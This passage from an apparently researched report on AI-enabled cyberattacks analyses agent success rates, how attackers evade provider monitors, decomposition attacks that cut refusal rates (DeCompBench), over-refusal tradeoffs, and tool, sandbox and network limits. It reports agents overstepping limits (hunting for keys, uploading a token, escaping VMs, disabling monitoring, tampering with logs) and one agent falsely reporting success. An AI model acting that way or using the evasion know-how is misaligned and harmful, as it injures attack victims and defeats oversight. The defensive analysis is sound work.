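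The higher figure depends on the pipeline detecting its failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs, in which the agents rarely detected their own mistakes and often could not recover from the first one. If an agent detects only half of its failed steps, the 95% drops to 59%. If a retry always fails for the same reason as the first try, it falls back to 36%.

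Break-ins are easier to check than many other kinds of work, because a password either opens an account or doesn't. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such feedback helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On a set of expert-level questions, repeated answers raised the models' success rate by 9 percentage points without feedback, and by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right. Feedback added much less on a software engineering test, where models mostly ended failed runs by repeating themselves, even after learning that they were wrong. Of all runs on that test, 31% ended this way, while only 0.3% used up their budget.

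Errors can also depend on one another across steps, which can make the whole attack either more or less likely to succeed. If all twenty steps succeeded or failed together, the attack would work 95% of the time without any retries, well above the 36% predicted for independent steps. But *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a model that did worse than independence predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. Long tasks may instead be harder from the start. In the same experiments, the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and those runs had hardly any time to accumulate errors.

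This uncertainty affects attempts to extrapolate from short tests to long attacks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent faces a constant chance of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. If so, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates from many different tasks cannot establish this, because mixing easy and hard tasks makes the chance of failure appear to decline even if it stays constant within each task. An assessor who wants to know how an agent performs on a forty-step attack should therefore test it on an attack of that length.

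Memory matters most in long attacks. A pipeline that can tell when a step fails but has to start again from the beginning would take about 36 steps on average to complete a twenty-step attack, counting the repeats. If it saves its progress and repeats only the failed step, it needs about 21. For a hundred-step attack, the averages are about 3,400 and 105. Saving progress can therefore make an impractical attack practical, although a pipeline that saves a false finding will also carry the mistake into every later session. Sperisen and colleagues saw progress being reused without anyone planning it, when one model found what a different model had left behind on a target and used it to save time and money.

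### Parallel targets and human labour

At the 8% success rate of the autumn 2026 website campaign, an attacker who tries one organisation will probably fail, but one who tries a hundred can expect about eight breaches. If the outcomes are correlated, the average stays the same but the number of breaches varies more. For example, if all hundred organisations run the same software, the attacker may breach most of them with a single method, or none if the software has been updated in time.

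Anthropic describes an attack of this type by GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that steals for money. The group found a way in that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in four days. The lone activist in the same report tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

Attackers can also aim parallel runs at a single target. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised success by 19 points on the expert-level questions, but by only 3 to 6 points on tasks that the agent must work through step by step in a persistent environment, as it does in a break-in. They did not run this comparison on security exercises. However, all ten models they tested on capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per run, so an attacker with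 more money can get more out of the same model.

Repeating the whole attempt also raises the chance of success. In May 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, three independent attempts would have a 66% chance of at least one success. An assessor who ran the test once would most likely have recorded a failure.

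All of this is feasible because people do less of the work. If each target took ten minutes of supervision, the upper figure in one of the GTG-1002 examples, one person could handle 48 targets in an eight-hour day, compared with two if each took four hours by hand. Anthropic argues that automation therefore lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the payoff much the same, so targets that were never worth the trouble become worth attacking.

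False leads add back some of the labour that a pipeline saves. If a pipeline produces 500 leads and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 42 hours. AISI had the same problem as a defender when it used models to look for weaknesses in its own computing environment. One model found a multi-step attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. But having models analyse source code, which had looked easy to set up, took more human time than any other approach, because only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the noise. An estimate that counts only tokens will therefore understate the cost of a pipeline for both attackers and defenders.

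### How volume exposes the attacker

Every retry, subtask and extra target sends more requests to a model, and if the attacker rents that model, the provider can read them. Suppose a monitor, a separate system that reads an agent's activity and flags or blocks harm, catches only one harmful request in 1,000. It would miss a single jailbroken reply 99.9% of the time, but over 3,000 harmful requests it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

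Clustering can undo this result too. If the monitor misses one request because it does not recognise that style of attack, it will probably miss the next 2,999 as well. If it has an even chance of missing every request in a given attack, and otherwise catches two requests in 1,000, its average catch rate is unchanged, but its chance of at least one catch falls from 95% to about 50%. Two monitors that look for different things would raise that chance more than one monitor with a slightly higher catch rate.

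Attackers can also spread their requests across accounts. If they divide 3,000 requests among 30 accounts, the monitor still has a 95% chance of catching at least one, but banning one account stops only a thirtieth of the operation unless the provider links the accounts.

Speed also affects whether a monitor can stop an attack in time. A monitor that catches one request in 1,000 makes its first catch after 1,000 requests on average, which takes about three minutes at five requests a second. That is quick enough to stop most intrusions if the catch triggers an immediate block, but if it goes into a queue for a human analyst, the attack may be over before anyone reads it. A more sensitive monitor would catch the attack sooner but would also flag more innocent customers. None of this applies to an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private equipment, because only the people under attack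 can notice the volume of requests.

### The same model with different scaffolding

Tests that run the same model in different pipelines come closest to isolating what the pipeline adds. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers and counted an attack as successful if it reached at least one key computer or set of data. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks with the best existing scaffolding they tried, and on 37 with their own, Incalmo. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 also succeeded on most of the networks with Incalmo, so the scaffolding mattered more than the size of the model in this experiment.

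The gap is so large partly because of the test's design. Anthropic, which took part in the work, noted about an earlier round on ten networks that the simulations had no active defences and that the team had built some of the tools with those scenarios in mind. An attacker facing an unfamiliar network would have to build more of the tools.

The advantage also shrinks as models improve. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) highlighted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could carry out a simulated version of the 2017 Equifax data breach with standard tools alone, while the older Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials, and on five of nine networks it still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so the best current models probably need specialised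 scaffolding less often.

Exchanging one general-purpose scaffold for another makes little difference. In *CyberPersistBench*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed 64 of 203 tasks in a basic agent loop and 66 in Claude Code. The large gains seem to come from adapting the scaffold to the task, which can take little computing. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an agent's capture-the-flag performance by more than 40% with the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip. A developer that tests a model once, in a plain loop, may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker will get from it.

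Long attacks are still difficult. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four recent models on simulated networks where the agent had to break through three layers in order, with one attempt and at most an hour for each network. Even with fuller information about the task, the best model failed on nearly half of the networks.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Laboratory tests show what scaffolding can add, but testing whether it distinguishes dangerous attackers in practice requires data on real accounts. The largest published set is Anthropic's. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised the activity on each, and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This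 produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, of Anthropic's own devising. As Guru and colleagues explain, the score has three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is. Agentic coding tools and programmatic access score highest.
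- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Anthropic adds them so that an account with clear intent and working malware still scores points even when no victim is known. The total ranks cases for attention and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The accounts were also selected from those Anthropic caught, so the figures reflect a change in its caseload and cannot be used to estimate what proportion of all attackers are dangerous.

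GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for its orchestration, the way it chained techniques together through an agent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) goes further and calls scaffolding the "more durable differentiator" between attackers.

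This claim about orchestration has less support than its prominence suggests, and it rests mainly on a close reading of one campaign. Comparing technique counts rules out one explanation for GTG-1002's score but does not establish another. An account needs full marks on every part to score 100, and threat and impact make up 65 of the points. A state-sponsored group with government victims would score highly on both even if its members typed every command themselves. As Guru and colleagues point out, ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so their observations could not show which of the other 831 accounts had built something similar.

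Across all the accounts, however, the strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues write that the attackers who gained most from AI all used it for hands-on work inside a victim's systems, but did not necessarily use it across several stages of an attack.

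Access through an agentic coding tool did not predict risk. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, and their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat interface or the API, even though the score gives extra points for riskier interfaces. The claim about orchestration could still be true, because using Claude Code is very different from building a framework like GTG-1002's. But a provider cannot identify its most dangerous customers by whether they use agents, and what the agents do inside other people's systems is a better guide.

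### Autonomy and severity

That study's score does not clearly separate autonomy from harm. Three months later, in its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. Autonomy made operations faster, larger and cheaper, but how badly a victim suffered depended on many other things.

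The cases in the previous section fit this. GTG-10007's unattended agents only collected public web pages. Among the three attacks that TrendAI compared, a person led the one with the most confirmed theft.

In the procedure above, autonomy therefore belongs in steps 3 to 5, because it raises the number of attempts and lowers their cost, and severity belongs in step 6. A hundred automated break-ins that each expose a mailing list may do less damage than one manual break-in at a hospital. An assessor who uses autonomy as a measure of severity will put too much effort into the mailing-list break-ins and too little into the hospital one.

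The distinction also affects how much an operator can rely on human approval. Requiring a person to approve each sensitive action slows a pipeline and limits how many targets it can reach. But it prevents a serious compromise only if the approver does not share the harmful goal, and in GTG-1002 the attackers themselves approved each escalation. When the user may be malicious, the worst damage one run can do depends on which systems and data the agent can access.

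## Testing whether models refuse a harmful goal, whole and in parts

Model providers train their models to decline certain requests, and this refusal is the first safeguard against a harmful goal. It is also one of the few safeguards against an attacker who builds a pipeline around a rented model, since the attacker controls nearly everything else. The refusal rate is the share of tasks that a model explicitly declines. A failed attempt at a harmful task does not count as a refusal, and a stronger model or a second try may well succeed.

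A refusal rate depends heavily on which tasks the test includes. If all of them are openly harmful, a model can score well while refusing requests from legitimate security staff, or while carrying out a harmful goal whenever someone splits it into small parts.

### A test set with four groups

A tester can catch both problems by sorting tasks by whether the request sounds harmful and whether carrying it out would serve a harmful goal. The table shows versions of the search for hacking tools in each of the four resulting groups.

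| Group | Example | Right response | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds harmful and is | A user asks for tools to break into a former employer's email | Refuse | Compliance with open misuse |
| Sounds harmful but is not | A red-team member asks for tools to attack a company server that is on the approved list | Help | Over-refusal |
| Sounds harmless but is not | An orchestrator asks a subagent to compare network inventory programs, for use on organisations that have not agreed to a scan | Stop the run, if the pipeline holds any evidence of the purpose | Failure to connect a task with its goal |
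| Plainly harmless | A user asks for accounting software that works with the company's bank | Help | Refusals without a reason, and tasks that the agent cannot do at all |

In the second and third groups, the right label depends on facts that are not in the task's wording. The tester should write those facts down for each task and decide which ones the agent can find out. When a red-team member and an attacker send identical requests and the agent sees nothing else, no training can make it answer both correctly every time. If the agent can look up the list of approved systems, the test measures whether it checks the list and acts on what it finds.

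In a useful variant, the user claims to have permission even though the target is not on the list. The attackers behind GTG-1002 relied on such a claim, and current models still differ in how readily they believe one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

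For harmless-sounding tasks, the tester should score the whole pipeline and not just the subagent. A subagent that receives only a request to compare inventory programs has no grounds for refusing, and refusing would also deny help to network administrators who make the same request. The tester has to check whether anything in the pipeline stopped the run before it did harm, and at which point.

The plainly harmless tasks provide a baseline. If an agent cannot complete a search for accounting software, its failure to complete a search for malware does not show that it is safe. The tester should also report results for the four groups separately, because a model can get a perfect score on the first group by refusing everything, or on the second by refusing nothing.

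### Running the test

Testers should run the tasks through the pipeline itself, with its own instructions and simulated tools, because results from a chat window may not hold in the pipeline. They should also test each role separately, because in ChaosGPT only the subagent refused, even though it and the orchestrator apparently ran on the same kind of model.

For every run, the tester needs to record whether the agent refused, at what step, and how much of the task it had completed by then. An agent that refuses at the last step of a data theft may have already copied the data.

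Small test sets leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose a model refuses all of 61 different harmful requests. It could still fail to refuse nearly 5% of such requests, since a model with that failure rate would refuse all 61 about one time in twenty. Running each request ten times does not solve this, because it adds no new requests to the test. Repetition does show how consistent the model is, which determines how much an attacker can gain by retrying.

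Attackers can also use one model to wear down another model's refusals, so testing with a fixed list of requests probably overstates how reliably a model refuses under attack.

### Refusals learned in chat

The case for testing the whole pipeline goes back to two early agent benchmarks. *AgentHarm* (2024) measured whether agents would carry out malicious tasks that take several tool calls. Its public portion has 176 prompts, built from 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. Its tools are hand-built imitations of services such as a search engine. Many leading models complied with a large number of openly malicious tasks without any jailbreak. When simple jailbreaks were used, the agents stayed coherent enough to carry out multi-step tasks. The researchers kept 30% of the tasks away from public model interfaces so that developers could not train on them, even by accident.

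AgentHarm showed that agents complied, but comparing them directly with chatbots requires giving both the same request. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, made that comparison with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours for agents that operate a web browser. They took many of the behaviours from existing chat tests and changed as little as possible. For example, a chat request for a harmful email became a request to write it in a mail program. Without a jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the behaviours as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. When the researchers added jailbreak methods designed for chatbots, the agent attempted all 100.

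Kumar and colleagues counted attempts whether or not the agent succeeded, so these figures measure willingness rather than damage. Just over half of the behaviours involved harmful interactions with a website, in which each action is usually innocent but the actions together cause harm. For instance, a single login attempt is ordinary, but repeatedly guessing somebody else's password is harmful.

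GPT-4o is an old model, so its 74% is no guide to current ones. The paired design is still worth copying because it shows how much of a model's refusal behaviour remains when the model is placed in a particular pipeline. The length of a run may also matter, since an agent that has been working for hours reads far more text than a chatbot answering one question. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested this by adding random padding to AgentHarm tasks, and describes agents' safety mechanisms as unstable when inputs are long. Testers should therefore place some harmful requests late in a long run.

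### Refusal rates in late 2026

Newer models refuse most openly malicious agent tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported two tests. In one, the models received 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, such as creating malware, and 61 dual-use or benign ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Each request was run ten times. In the other, they received 112 malicious tasks that involved operating a computer, including surveillance and large-scale abuse of online services.

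| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Dual-use and benign coding requests completed | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests in Claude Code and the most in the computer-use test. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model's refusal rate with one set of tools will hold with another, even when the same company ran both tests.

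The two coding columns also show some tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. Opus 5 was the most helpful with legitimate security work and the least likely to refuse malicious work, while Sonnet 5 was the least helpful and tied for the most likely to refuse. Anthropic had described a similar tradeoff when it released Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned away more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 figures, reports a change in the opposite direction. Among the models it compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of help on dual-use and benign security tasks and the lowest refusal rate on malicious ones. The tradeoff is not fixed, though, since Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 5's refusals and helped with more of the legitimate requests.

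These results are for the models without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, so a live service may block requests that the model alone would accept. They also predate Anthropic's newest release, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same harmful workplace tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol refused 93.7% of them and Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4%. Refusal rates from different test sets can't be compared this way, because the rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini refused 88% of the tasks in that study, but when the researchers ran it on the malicious tasks from two earlier benchmarks, it refused 46% on one and 24% on the other.

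### DeCompBench

All of these rates apply to harmful tasks that the model sees whole. A decomposition attack splits a harmful goal into tasks that each look harmless, as the attackers did in GTG-1002. Kothamasu and colleagues built DeCompBench to measure how such attacks affect refusals. They released the benchmark in June 2026 and later revised it.

DeCompBench places an agent in a simulated workplace with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat system. Its 253 tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of the steps in an attack and how they depend on each other. A program filled in the templates with specific actions, GPT-4o turned each result into a request that names only the final aim, and the researchers checked every task. In about one task in nine,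 the agent also has to deal with simulated colleagues.

The design requires the whole task to be harmful, to need several dependent steps, and to be too hard for a weak model without safety training, while each part must be harmless by itself. To check that the parts were harmless, the researchers showed all 1,522 of them separately to three guard models, which are trained to label unsafe text. The guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless.

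The researchers then tested seven models on each task in two forms, either as a single request or as about six subtasks given in order. They cleared the agent's conversation history after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account every time. The agent could build on earlier work only through the files and records it had left in the workplace.

A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks. It counted as a full success only if it passed every check on the outcome, such as whether a particular row had appeared in a database.

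| Model | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

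Six of the seven models refused 88.3 to 96.4% of the whole tasks, but only 5.5 to 16.6% of the split ones. They fully succeeded on at most 2.8% of the tasks when whole and on 42.7 to 68.3% when split. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open-weight model that refused few of the whole tasks.

When a split attack fell short, it was usually because the agents made mistakes. Between 68 and 97% of the incomplete split tasks, depending on the model, involved no refusal at all. The agents sent malformed commands, lost values between subtasks, or produced obvious forgeries of records. One agent misread a colleague's reply and used the wrong value in every later step, while reporting success throughout. GTG-1002's operators had the same trouble with Claude.

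An incomplete attack could still do damage. In 57% of the failed GPT-5-mini runs, the first error came in the last third of the sequence, after the earlier steps had already taken effect. Across the seven models, the split attacks passed between 62% and 87% of all individual checks.

The two strongest models succeeded less often than their smaller relatives. Refusals, which might reflect better safety training, explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 5 refused about 8 percentage points more of the split tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its success rate was 25 points lower. Kothamasu and colleagues read the runs and blamed overthinking. That is not a reliable safeguard, because developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it.

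### Two effects of splitting

Splitting a task hides its purpose but also does the agent's planning, and DeCompBench's success rates combine the two effects. The five OpenAI and Anthropic models refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks and completed none of the rest. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused so few tasks that its results separate the effects more clearly. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it fully completed about 21% of the whole ones and about 33% of the split ones. The tasks in the two groups are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that splitting made the work easier as well as less suspicious. The fall in refusals is therefore the better measure of how splitting affects the safeguard, though the rise in success is closer to what an attacker would care about.

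The researchers also gave the whole tasks to a weak model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed. It never refused, but it completed none of the tasks. An attacker who wants a model to carry out one of these goals whole therefore needs a more capable one, and the capable models mostly refuse. This is good evidence that refusals in strong models are useful. Weak models may still be dangerous in a pipeline. The researchers did not give this one the split tasks, but Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed nearly a third of them.

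### How small refusal rates add up

If a model has a 2% chance of refusing each of six subtasks, and the refusals are independent, the chance that it refuses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. This is within the measured range of 5.5 to 16.6%, which corresponds to a refusal rate of roughly 1 to 3% per subtask.

These figures show that current models refuse the parts of a harmful task rarely enough for splitting to help an attacker, a question the previous section left open. If a model refuses 90% of whole tasks and its refusals of parts are independent, splitting a task into six parts helps when the model refuses each part less than about 32% of the time. The measured models refuse parts far less often than that. Even if a model that refused one part of a task always refused the others too, the rate per subtask could not exceed 16.6%, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6-sol refused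 anything.

The same threshold shows why more refusal training is unlikely to close the gap. To refuse split tasks as often as whole ones, a model would have to decline about a third of the subtasks, which the researchers designed to look like ordinary office work. If honest employees each made six such requests, that model would also decline at least one request from about 90% of them. A separate filter that reads each message does little better. If its flags were independent, a guard model that flags 3% of subtasks would flag at least one part of about 17% of the attacks, which is about what GPT-5.6-sol achieved by refusing.

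GPT-5.6-sol refused more split tasks than GPT-5, so some progress is possible. Gains will probably be easiest on subtasks that still reveal part of the purpose. When nothing in a subtask distinguishes it from legitimate work, information about the purpose has to come from elsewhere in the pipeline.

### How far the DeCompBench results apply

Several features of the experiment limit what an assessor can take from it, and they do not all point in the same direction.

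The tasks are set in a simulated workplace, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. This is closer to misconduct by a dishonest employee, or by an intruder who already has access, than to GTG-1002's attacks on outside organisations. None of the results measure how often a break-in split into parts would succeed against a network that people are defending.

GPT-4o split the tasks into parts. A current model or a patient person might write parts that lead to fewer refusals and mistakes, so the benchmark may understate the danger. It may also overstate it, because the researchers wrote tasks that would divide cleanly, and real goals may not. When they ran GPT-5-mini on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark made by adapting existing tasks for splitting, refusals fell only from 46% to 24% and full success rose from 33% to 49%. These changes are in the same direction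 as those on the researchers' own benchmark, but much smaller.

GPT-4o also helped judge the outcomes in the quarter of checks that fixed rules did not decide. In a sample of 150 of these, it agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time. An error rate of 9% could move the success figures by several points, which is small compared with a rise of more than 40 points.

GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 were each run on the benchmark only once to save money. With 253 tasks, chance could shift a refusal rate of 16.6% up or down by 4 or 5 points. The gap between GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on split tasks could therefore be due to chance, but the fall in refusal rates from over 90% to under 17% could not.

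For a defender, the most important omission in DeCompBench is a monitor that reads the subtasks together. The benchmark measures how refusals perform alone, and a system that reads a whole run might catch attacks that get past refusals on the separate subtasks. DeCompBench also has no legitimate tasks, so it covers only the first and third groups of the four-group test and does not measure over-refusal. Anthropic's coding test includes dual-use and benign requests but has no separate category for harmless-sounding parts of a harmful goal. An operator who wants results for all four groups will have to combine tests or write some of the tasks.

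### Which refusal rate an operator should expect

The whole-task and split-task refusal rates apply to different setups. When a malicious user types a goal into a company's own platform, the orchestrator receives the whole goal before dividing it, so the operator can reasonably expect a refusal rate near the whole-task rate, provided it has tested the orchestrator and not just the subagents. A user who learns this can submit the parts separately, in which case the lower split-task rate applies.

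An attacker who builds the pipeline can avoid showing the whole goal to any model that would refuse it. The attacker can split the task by hand or with an open-weight model, so that the rented model sees only the parts. The refusal rate on split tasks is therefore the relevant measure for this attacker, and an assessor who uses the 90% figures from a system card will greatly overestimate the protection.

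The operator needs separate tests for a hijacked pipeline, where the user's own request is legitimate, because neither rate covers that case. These tests plant instructions in the material the agent reads and record whether the agent follows them.

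## Limiting the tools that agents can reach

An attacker who splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking parts gets past most refusals, because no single part reveals the purpose. Limits on tools work even when the purpose is unknown. If an agent has no network route to a stranger's server, it cannot attack that server, however its task is worded. Retrying doesn't help either, because a fixed rule blocks every attempt.

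These limits cannot prevent harm that an agent does with access it needs for its job. An agent that keeps a company's accounts, for example, must be able to write to them, so it could also falsify them. But limits on tools do cap the damage from a single run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

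### Tools and permissions

An operator has to start by listing the tools and recording what each one can change and whether anyone can reverse the change. A tool's name doesn't reliably show this. A calendar tool may only read appointments or may also delete them, and a tool that runs commands can do anything that its account can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, which stops an agent from picking up a malicious tool during a run. Maintaining the list takes staff time because tools change and somebody has to check each new version. Operators can usually tell from the logs that a list is incomplete, because an agent has used a listed tool to do something that nobody had recorded it could do.

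The operator of a pipeline with several agents also has to consider their permissions together. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, together they can leak the records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across an organisation's agents at the design stage.

The operator then gives each agent only the permissions that its task needs, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. The agencies' guidance applies this rule to time as well as scope, so an agent loses any extra rights as soon as the subtask that required them ends. The agencies also want the system to check permissions at every request, because an agent checked only at start-up can keep a permission it no longer needs. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions.

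Permissions should limit the inputs an agent can give a tool, as well as which tools it can use. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that in some realistic tests of customer-service agents, a tool will carry out any correctly formatted request, even one that company policy forbids. The policy is only a document that the model is supposed to follow, so no error appears when the model misapplies it. An operator could instead let the agent issue refunds only up to a fixed sum, and only on the order the customer asked about.

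Tight permissions make some legitimate tasks fail. Staff then ask for wider access, which the operator may never withdraw. An audit can find excess access by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it has used. A more urgent sign of excess access is an agent doing something for a user that the user had no right to do directly, as in the agencies' example of the insider who had an update agent delete firewall logs.

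### Passwords and keys

An agent that can read a password can also copy it into a message or use it for another purpose. This happens even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other keys, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager models trying to finish the job.

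The usual remedy is to keep the key in a separate program, which attaches it to permitted requests and returns only the results. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and it notes that an intruder could exploit logged-in sessions. Keeping keys away from the agent prevents thefts like the one in which suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen token to take over a company's cloud systems. The agent can still misuse any request the program permits, so the choice of permitted requests still matters.

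Somebody has to build and maintain that program, and older services that accept only a permanent password are hard to integrate with it. The operator can detect a leaked key when it turns up on an unexpected machine, but only if each agent has its own identity. When five agents use one account, the operator cannot tell from the log which of them acted.

### Isolated environments

An agent that runs code should do so in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the operator's other systems, so that a harmful program damages only the sandbox. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of weaknesses in agent benchmarks, includes a checklist that also suits ordinary operators. Under this checklist, the agent should have no administrator rights by default, no connection to the software that controls the host machine, and permission to write only to a dedicated working folder on the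 host. The study also recommends reviewing permissions for each task, because a single broad default gives most tasks more access than they need.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Operators must configure each new capability, and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. Operators who find this tiresome tend to add exceptions, which weaken the sandbox.

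A capable agent may also break out of the environment meant to contain it. The NCSC warns that agents can discover weaknesses in the controls around them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that incident reviews show determined agents can escape even virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. Audits found that some agents had also disabled monitoring and tampered with logs, so an operator should treat a gap in the logs as a possible escape.

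Abdollahi and colleagues' system, Airlock, puts a second virtual machine between the agent and everything else. All network and storage traffic passes through it, so the operator's rules hold even if the agent takes complete control of its own machine. Airlock slowed file operations and small network messages by less than 15%, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. The researchers consider this overhead limited for typical agent tasks, though it would matter for an agent that moves large datasets.

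### Network destinations and local tool servers

Restricting network destinations does more than any other fixed limit to protect other organisations from an operator's agents. The NCSC advises blocking all connections by default where possible, then allowing the ones a task requires, either from a list of addresses or through a proxy (a program that relays traffic) that can inspect and interpret requests to the service. The proxy is useful because allowing an address permits harmful uses of it as well as safe ones. A site that hosts software for millions of developers also hosts attackers' files, and an agent can upload stolen data to it as easily as download a program. A suitable proxy can allow downloads and refuse uploads.

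The main drawback of limiting agents to a list of permitted sites is interrupted work, since software installations and research tasks reach many sites that nobody thought to list. Blocked connections also give the operator an early warning. One blocked attempt probably means the list is missing an entry, but attempts to reach hundreds of unrelated addresses look like scanning. If the limit fails, the signs are less obvious, such as an unusually large upload to a permitted site.

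Operators can easily overlook the machine the agent runs on. Developers often run tool servers there without a login, assuming that only the machine's owner can reach them. In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack it named AutoJack, which defeats this assumption. Its researchers studied a development version of AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft program for building agent prototypes. They found that if a browsing agent opened a malicious web page, the page could make an MCP server on the same machine start programs. The server trusted connections from its own machine, where the agent's browser was also running.

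The developers fixed the flaw before any packaged release, so it affected only people who had built the program from source during a limited period. But the assumption behind the flaw is common in developer tools. Microsoft recommends that local tool servers authenticate every caller and start only approved programs. It also recommends running the browsing agent under a different identity from the developer's, in a container or separate virtual machine, so that a hijacked agent does not inherit all of the developer's permissions.

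### Spending, rate and run length

The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. These limits also catch ordinary faults, such as two agents repeatedly handing the same task back and forth.

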